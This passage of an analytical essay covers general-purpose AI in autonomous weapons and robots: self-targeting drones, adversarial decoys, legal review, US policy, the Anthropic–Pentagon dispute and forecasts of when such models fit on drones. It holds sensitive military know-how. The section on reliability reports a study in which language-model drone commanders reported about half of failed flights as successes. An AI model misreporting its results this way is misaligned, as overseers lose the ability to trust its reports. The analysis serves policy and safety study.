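All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war. Still, readable targeting code is much better evidence of self-targeting than a missing antenna, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. A CSIS analyst called these the first documented deaths from a Russian self-targeting drone, but Bondar had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April, so there may have been earlier deaths that weren't documented.

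The short list of targets did not make this drone safe. It killed the three people because it couldn't get round a building, so a more accurate detector probably wouldn't have saved them. If it had flown perfectly, it would have attacked a petrol station, because people had trained it to look for such targets. The strike is therefore weak evidence about whether general models would be better than narrow ones. Russian drones hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in 24 days that July, and it isn't clear how many of the drones flew without a pilot.

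### Scout AI's demonstration

A narrow detector may label a burnt-out tank as a tank because that is its only suitable class. Steckler explains that telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, or a combatant from a civilian, takes a more sophisticated model. Developers have responded with systems that combine images with language-based reasoning, but these are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations.

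The US startup Scout AI gave one such demonstration at a closed test in California. According to TechSpot's summary of a Wired report, someone entered a command and a large general model turned it into a plan, which smaller general models on a ground vehicle and several drones then carried out. Without human intervention, the vehicle drove to its assigned point and released the drones, and one of them found an unarmed truck and blew it up.

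In TechSpot's account, the general models sent commands to driving and flight software already in the machines. This is closer to a planner calling existing skills than to a VLA, though people often discuss this kind of system as one. The planner design is easier to test.

One successful trial is weak evidence of reliability, since by the formula behind the rule of three it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Destroying one truck at a test site also doesn't show how the system would handle decoys, jamming or bystanders. Scout AI expects the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. Its technology chief says the software is designed to follow rules of engagement and international law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs this kind of experimentation to stay competitive, but doubts that anyone can easily verify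 such models when similar civilian models still fail at online shopping.

### Testing against an enemy

Civilian testers assume that conditions after the test will resemble those during it, but in war an enemy deliberately changes them. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Steckler recounts that US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in enemy AI.

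Suppose a vision model misses every vehicle under one kind of cover and detects all others. If one in 200 vehicles in a test has that cover, the model's error rate is 0.5%. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts every vehicle under that cover, the error rate rises to 100%, and the test result, though correct, no longer indicates how well the model performs. This is also a common-cause failure, because the enemy can deliberately trigger it in every drone that uses the same model.

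Mistaking something else for a target is worse for civilians than missing a real target. A decoy beside a house may draw an attack onto the house. Because a general model can read, the words on a painted sign might also influence it in a way they couldn't influence a simple detector. Testers therefore need an opposing team that tries to cause both kinds of error. Like the deliberate searches in simulation, this finds failures but doesn't measure how often they would happen in use.

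Test data is scarce too. Waymo's latest dataset has more than 500,000 hours of driving from the places where its cars will operate, according to Steckler, and nothing like it exists for unfamiliar battlefields. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI programme said its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A general model may need fewer military examples to learn a task because it has already learned a lot from the web, but testers still need as many examples as before to measure how well it does the task.

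The version of a model that runs on a drone may also perform worse than the laboratory version. The best object detectors that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

Losing communications is a harder problem for an armed drone than for a civilian one, which can land or fly home. If the armed drone calls off its attack whenever the link fails, the enemy can stop every attack by jamming. The drone can instead continue, but then nobody can stop it if civilians approach the target. For example, if the link fails a minute before impact, a bus travelling at 15 metres per second could be 900 metres away when contact is lost and still reach the target in time to be hit. Armed forces most want autonomy in situations where supervision is hardest, so a reviewer should insist on results from tests with the link cut. Tests with a working link measure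 the combined performance of the drone and its operator.

### Distinction and proportionality

The law of armed conflict has two main rules for choosing targets. Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objects, and must spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

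Distinction looks like a classification task, but the same classifier can be acceptable in one place and terrible in another. Suppose a model recognises 95% of combatants and mistakes 1% of civilians for combatants. In a town where ten out of 1,000 people are combatants, it marks on average

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 combatants

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilians

so more than half of the people it marks are civilians. In a trench with 990 combatants and ten civilians, nearly everyone it marks is a combatant. Approval based on the 1% figure alone would be meaningless without a statement of where the weapon may operate.

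Proportionality is harder to test because there is no correct label to compare a model's answer with. The answer depends on what the commander expects to gain, which isn't in the image, and two experienced lawyers can disagree about the same video. Testers could compare the model's answers with those of a panel of officers and lawyers, but that would measure only agreement with the panel. It would be simpler to leave the judgement to a person and restrict the weapon to an area and a period for which that judgement still holds.

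Steckler points out that rules of engagement for autonomous systems don't yet exist. Human crews may return fire in self-defence without the usual clearance, which took five minutes to an hour in past wars. Nobody has settled whether a machine can act in self-defence.

### Legal review of a weapon without fixed functions

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Such reviews depend on the lawyers knowing what the weapon does.

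| Question for the reviewer | Narrow model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| What can it attack? | The object types on its list | Possibly anything an order can describe |
| How often is it wrong? | Tests with labelled images of each type | Tests of each kind of order in each kind of place |
| What can change its behaviour? | Retraining or new software | Also a new prompt, or a new way of feeding it images |
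| What will investigators have afterwards? | The image, the box and the score | Perhaps a written explanation as well, which may not match what caused the attack |

A reviewer can sensibly approve a general model only for a stated use. The approval would cover one frozen version with fixed prompts, used against named types of target, in one kind of area, for a limited time, and only after an order in a set form. This resembles the list of permitted tasks for the warehouse robot. Any other use would need another review. Some commanders would prefer the narrow model, because these limits leave the general one so little flexibility.

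Another approach is to review the weapon once and hold the commander responsible for each order, as with a rifle. A commander knows what a rifle will do, but nobody can predict what a general model will do with an unusual order, and the commander would still be responsible for the result.

Lawyers also have to decide what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. A review of Scout AI's drone alone would leave out the model that made the plan. But a definition this broad could bring many ordinary military computer systems into the review, which would leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

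### The US directive and the capacity to test

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to Lawfare, the directive bans no type of weapon and only sets out when one needs an extra review by senior officials. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review, according to an older primer from the Congressional Research Service.

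The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person approving each attack. That person can exercise judgement only if they know roughly what the weapon will do, so a less predictable model makes the requirement harder to meet.

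Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. In 2023 it repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for resolving this by updating the existing definitions.

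US policy shifted towards faster adoption of military AI in 2026. The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January, calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and sets out a role for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

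The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the June order as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and people accountable. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. A yearly review is a good idea for models that change this quickly, provided they are also tested between reviews.

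A Senate committee proposed stricter rules the same month. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that would require a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a register of failures and near misses, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A narrow detector can easily supply the data, but a general model's logic is harder to record because its written reasoning can differ from what it does. That summer it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft.

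The Pentagon's operational test office would have to test these systems against enemies that adapt. But a May 2025 memorandum cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, according to Steckler, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, demand for tests is rising, and a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

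Steckler argues that how widely armed forces use these systems will depend on trust, which depends on testing as well as capability. In 2024, a US warship captain delayed installing an AI update during fighting with the Houthis because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Switchblade drones reached the field quickly after limited tests, then performed poorly against jamming on the battlefield in Ukraine. But thorough testing can be very slow. The Navy's unmanned Fire Scout helicopter took six years to go from first flight to clearance for operations, and the Navy decided to retire it five years later.

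In Ukraine, approval can take as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This works for cheap drones with a human pilot, where a failure usually means losing one drone. It works much less well if the failure is an attack on civilians. To show in two weeks that a weapon makes such an error in fewer than one in 10,000 attacks, testers would need more than 2,100 error-free trials a day. A country fighting for survival may still accept the risk, because people also die when a weapon is fielded too late.

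### Whether general models should use force

The best argument for general models is that they may understand context. A model that can recognise an ambulance, a funeral or a man waving a white cloth could prevent attacks that a tank detector would permit. This is plausible but poorly tested. The small general models tested on robot recordings missed nearly all the unsafe moments, even though those robots faced no enemy.

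One cautious use would be to let a general model call off an attack but never start one. Its mistakes would then spare lawful targets. An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on military lorries, although that is a war crime.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This objection applies more strongly to general models, because they behave in a wider range of ways and even restarting one has changed its output. Supporters can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too, although an officer can question a soldier and a court can punish one.

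Anthropic's objection was about reliability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. In a test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, software written by a later Claude model flew a drone into a wall, which is consistent with Amodei's claim.

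Since January, the Pentagon has required vendors to accept "any lawful use", which leaves the decision about autonomous weapons to the government. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute with Anthropic was about possible future uses, since the Pentagon isn't publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

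The two positions are closer on the law than they sound. A weapon so unreliable that nobody can direct it at military targets alone is already unlawful, so "any lawful use" excludes it. The dispute is over who judges the evidence of reliability. One can reasonably argue that an elected government should do this instead of a company, but the argument is weaker if the government has little capacity to produce the evidence.

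OpenAI signed a replacement deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Hiebert reports that OpenAI's national security chief said its models would run only in the cloud and so couldn't go directly into weapons. Running only in the cloud does rule out weapons that must work without a network connection. It is less of a barrier for connected weapons, since RT-2 controlled robots from the cloud in 2023. A cloud model can also plan an attack that other software carries out. The contract's terms on use therefore matter more than where the model runs.

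### The UN talks

International rules won't settle these questions soon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years working on a possible accord. The final text doesn't commit anyone to binding rules, although seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement.

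*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The talks take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. Voluntary agreements have also lost support. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

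## Estimating when the switch becomes likely

The Geneva talks will go on for two more years, and the models available to drone builders will change a good deal in that time. Whether general models replace narrow ones in a particular machine depends on four thresholds:

- Reliability: the model does the job at least as well as whatever does it now.
- Speed: it reacts soon enough for the machine's surroundings.
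- Fit: the machine can carry the computer and power it.
- Evidence: whoever approves the machine accepts the case for it.

A model can pass one of these years before another, so a date for one isn't a date for the switch.

### Which threshold comes last

| Setting | Threshold likely to come last | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arms | Reliability | The models run on robot computers, a stationary arm can wait, and a scanner can keep people safe |
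| Homes | Reliability, then evidence | The robot has to recognise dangers that no simple sensor detects |
| Roads | Evidence | Cars already run end-to-end models on board, but serious crashes are too rare to count quickly |
| Aviation | Evidence | Nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements |
| Small military drones | Fit and speed, then reliability | The drone can carry little, and an enemy can jam its link to a larger computer |

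Self-driving cars haven't fully passed the reliability threshold either. Steckler points out that Waymo still uses remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to guide its cars through difficult situations.

In civil aviation, the hardware is improving faster than the approval process. The delivery company Wing is evaluating a new NVIDIA computer that could give its drones more processing for less power (Ryan, 2026, *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones*). The situation is nearly the reverse for military drones, since Ukraine can approve a system in two weeks.

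### GovAI's estimate for drones

The most direct forecast for military drones is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published by the research organisation GovAI in November 2026. It concludes that general models can't yet match human drone operators. Small, narrow models react quickly but can't handle many battlefield decisions. Large general models can make complex, context-dependent decisions, but they are too slow for many drone tasks, and nobody has shown that they stay reliable when conditions vary. Even so, GovAI expects armed forces to field less robust systems where mistakes matter less, such as on unarmed missions or in places without civilians or friendly troops.

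More capable models also need heavier, costlier chips that use more power. A drone can instead run the model on a computer elsewhere, but then it depends on a link that an enemy can jam. GovAI therefore expects advanced autonomy to appear first on drones that use remote computers and on a few large, expensive drones. Small, mass-produced drones would have more limited abilities.

GovAI estimates it will take "at least one to three years" before systems as capable as today's frontier models fit on most drones, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. That means late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest. The estimate covers only what a drone can physically carry, and GovAI notes that drones will also need better task performance and lower latency. Testing, approval and crew training will add more time.

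Another problem with treating this estimate as a date for the switch is that it is for a model as good as today's best, and GovAI finds that today's best can't reliably do a drone operator's job. A drone carrying such a model in 2029 would still fall short of a human operator unless developers had also made the model better at flying missions.

Drone builders also need permission to use the model. The leading US companies keep their models' parameters private, don't prioritise making them run outside data centres, and may refuse to put them in combat zones where an enemy could steal them. The best open-weight models (those with downloadable parameters) are Chinese, so the US military may have to choose between those and weaker American ones. US firms lead in chips for drones, but Russia and China use the same NVIDIA Jetson computers.

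GovAI recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of pilots while preparing for rapid gains. It also recommends that the military collect training data and develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human decision-making standards in harsh conditions. GovAI asks AI companies to consider giving vetted defence firms coding tools with fewer safeguards. It accepts that speeding up autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns, but thinks companies should weigh them against the risk of relying on Chinese or less reliable models.

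### Six halvings

A rough version of the estimate for fit takes one line. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every T months, then going from M₀ to M₁ takes

t = T × log₂(M₀ ÷ M₁)

Suppose a frontier model needs 1,000 GB and a drone's computer has 16 GB to spare. The figures are illustrative, because the leading companies don't publish their models' sizes. But 1,000 GB is a plausible order of magnitude. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters, or 1,100 GB at 8 bits each. Getting from 1,000 to 16 takes about six halvings:

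1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 31 → 16

At six months each, that is three years. At three and a half months each, it is 21 months.

| Memory available | Halvings from 1,000 GB | At 3.5 months each | At 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB, as on the Jetson AGX Thor | 3 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 64 GB, as in NVIDIA's car computer | 4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 16 GB, for a small drone | 6 | 21 months | 36 months |
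| 8 GB, for a cheaper drone | 7 | 24 months | 42 months |

The estimates are less sensitive to the starting size than to the halving time. If the frontier model actually needs 2,000 GB, every row gets only one more halving, but a mistake in the halving time changes the whole answer in proportion.

### Measured rates

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known measurement of the halving time. It covers 29 open language models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. For each model, the researchers estimated how many parameters a reference model would need for the same score, and divided that by the model's actual number of parameters. The highest ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion that had come out four months earlier. The same group put the doubling time at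 3.5 months using data up to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

None of those tests involves controlling a machine, and robot models provide only a crude check. RT-2 had 55 billion parameters in July 2023, and π0.7 has about 5 billion in 2026. That is three and a half halvings in roughly three years, or one about every ten months. At that rate, a suitable model for the drone would be five years away. But π0.7 does much more than RT-2 did, so a model that only matched RT-2 could probably be smaller still, which would make the real rate faster.

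The main objection to the calculation is that some abilities can't be packed into a smaller model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separates skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, from facts, which a model has to store. A founding year, for example, can't be worked out from anything else, and models store only about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Across 100 open-weight models, newer models didn't know measurably more than older ones of the same size. A model halved in size six times could therefore hold only about a sixty-fourth as many facts.

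It is hard to judge how much a drone or robot would lose. It may need to recognise an unusual ambulance or a rare warning sign, though it doesn't need to know when a bridge opened. Knowledge of rare things is one of the main reasons for wanting a general model, so a builder should test for it separately instead of assuming that a small model with a high reasoning score has kept it.

Xiao and colleagues add that compressing an existing model usually produces a worse model for its size than training a good small one. If most of the progress comes from newly trained models, the one that fits on the drone won't be the frontier model people tested years earlier, so it will need its own evidence.

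A more direct way to estimate the delay is to look at what small computers can run now. The research group Epoch AI found that models running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The formula gives a longer delay, 17 to 30 months, for the card's 32 GB, perhaps because the frontier models of the time needed less than 1,000 GB. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and it cautions that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a card like this would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months, which is close to the formula's lower estimate.

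### Waiting for an open model

Drone builders can't download the frontier models, so they have to wait for an open-weight model of equal ability that someone can shrink. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

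The lag is probably longer for unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Nobody seems to have measured it for flying drones.

Adding three months to the faster estimate and six to the slower one gives

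21 + 3 = 24 months

36 + 6 = 42 months

or late 2028 to mid-2030 for a 16 GB drone. A frontier company that decided to train a small version for drones could do it sooner.

### Power and speed

A model that fits in a drone's memory may still need too much power to run in flight. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives 5 to 25 watts for small onboard computers and at least 300 to 380 watts for each data-centre processor. Drone batteries hold 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram, so a half-kilogram battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram holds 100 watt-hours. On a half-hour flight, a 25-watt computer would use 12.5 watt-hours, an eighth of the charge. A 350-watt processor would need 175 watt-hours, so it would empty the battery before the flight ended even if the propellers used no power.

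Reading the parameters takes time too. At the Jetson AGX Thor's memory speed, a 16 GB model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before acting needs almost 12 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 175 metres in that time. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are faster.

*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) shows the effect in simulated flights. With cloud computing, models of 8 and 11 billion parameters produced continuous flight paths. On a small graphics processor, their answers came so late that the drones hovered in loops and drifted off course. A model with 1.8 billion parameters was fast enough on that processor, but it completed only 80% of its missions, which is far from reliable.

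The builder can avoid part of this by giving the model less to do. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small models that only choose among actions such as continuing, returning to base or asking for help, while other software flies the drone. Four open models did well without special training. Individual answers sometimes differed even when overall accuracy was similar, so developers still have to test on the drone's own hardware. This kind of planner could be ready years before a general model that flies the drone itself.

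### Reliability

No trend line for reliability is as good as the one for size. Two results on Ember-0, a test with real two-armed robots, allow a very rough guess. GPT-6 Astra failed 80.4% of its trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 58.8% two months later. If the failure rate keeps falling by 27% every two months, it will reach 1% after about another 26 months and one in 10,000 about 29 months after that.

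Two data points can't establish a trend, and these models are far too large to run on board a robot. But in other cases too, getting from a good demonstration to a system that rarely fails can probably take as long as getting to the demonstration. The best runs also reach a given level of performance before average runs do, by about six months in Drone-Bench, so a first success doesn't show that a model is reliable.

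Models' reports of their own progress are also unreliable. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested 22 language models as drone commanders in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones. The models reported about half of the failed flights as successes and couldn't keep track of mission time. The paper recommends treating the language model as an "untrustworthy commander" and using the mission-tracking software to determine whether a mission is finished. Measuring reliability therefore requires a record produced independently of the model.

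### Other forecasts

Roboticists disagree about whether large language models will replace robot models at all, and those who spoke to Williams gave no dates. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it "totally possible" for one large model to do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that GPT-6 Astra would take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot. Both objections could weaken as models shrink.

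Lee compares robotics with language models, which took about five years to get from GPT-3 in 2020 to the coding agent Claude Code in 2025. Lee treats RT-2, from July 2023, as the robotics equivalent of GPT-3. If robotics also takes five years, capable general robots would arrive in mid-2028. The comparison may be too optimistic, since language models learned from existing text, while somebody has to collect the data for robots.

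Data scarcity is also a large part of the sceptics' case. Steckler reports that unmanned ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do, because there is too little training data. More data can even make a system perform worse at first. When developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so hard to avoid accidents that they caused more.

Institutions can change more slowly than the technology. The US Army took twelve years to develop and settle on a new fitness test, and Steckler expects new ways of fighting to take longer. A war against an equal opponent would remove most of the barriers, though not all the technical ones.

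The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (2026), an article in an Australian defence publication, traces today's hand-flown attack drones to research from around 2012. Commercial use followed within three to four years, and widespread military use in 2022. The breakthrough in autonomous drone racing came in 2023. Assuming a similar delay, the article puts reliable autonomy on a simple battlefield no earlier than 2026 to 2028. If it takes the full ten years that widespread military use took, the date would be 2033. The scientist who led the racing research thinks it will more likely take decades, because no battlefield is as predictable as a laboratory.

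An expert panel has set goals for a similar date. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) calls for fleets of 10 to 50 drones to complete 99% of their missions without human help by 2035, in controlled environments. It also calls for tools that can monitor networks of up to 100,000 parameters in flight and raise an alarm within 10 milliseconds. π0.7 has 50,000 times as many parameters. The panel's targets are research goals rather than predictions, but it presumably doesn't expect to meet them soon. Its caution is about reliability and evidence, so it is compatible with GovAI's much earlier date for fit.

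The forecasts suggest very different dates for different machines. The switch has begun for warehouse arms. Before 2030, regulators that accept a safety case could plausibly approve driverless cars that rely mainly on a general model. Small drones may be able to run models as capable as today's best between 2028 and 2030, with reliability coming later. For home robots and certified aircraft, the switch will probably take until the 2030s. These last two estimates are the weakest because no measured trend supports them.

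### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line for the gap between open and closed models and forecast that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The two used different indexes, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap hadn't closed.

Dborin had half expected this. The gap averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost constant at just under five months, and that constant average turned out to be the better predictor. The halving calculation also extends a trend, and it could fail in the same way if the measured rate reflects progress on a few popular tests.

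Forecasts about autonomous weapons have a mixed record. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. By April 2026, Bondar had concluded that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat. This may not mean that The Strategist's earliest forecast date, published the same month, had been met, because the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike that July was autonomous but unreliable, and its model was probably narrow. Armed forces that accept failures can adopt autonomy early, and they may not wait for general models.

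### Signs that a threshold has been passed

| Threshold | Convincing sign | Weaker sign that may come sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A fleet needs less human help per job while the jobs get harder | A video of a success, or the model's own report of one |
| Speed | The supplier guarantees the slowest response on the machine's own computer | A typical response time in a data centre |
| Fit | A 16 GB model matches today's best and runs for a whole flight with the radio off | The model loads into the drone's memory |
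| Evidence | An authority approves the machine, then approves an update without requiring every test again | The company says it follows a standard |

A precise sign of fit would be a 16 GB open model that scores 368 on the index Raschka used, matching Claude Fable 5.2. For reliability in war, the number of pilots in training may be more informative than any benchmark, because an army that trusted its drones to fly themselves would need far fewer pilots.

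Insurance prices could provide a similar sign in the warehouse. If an insurer with several years of accident records charges no more for robots with a VLA than for the old ones, the operator has good reason to think the new robots are about as safe.
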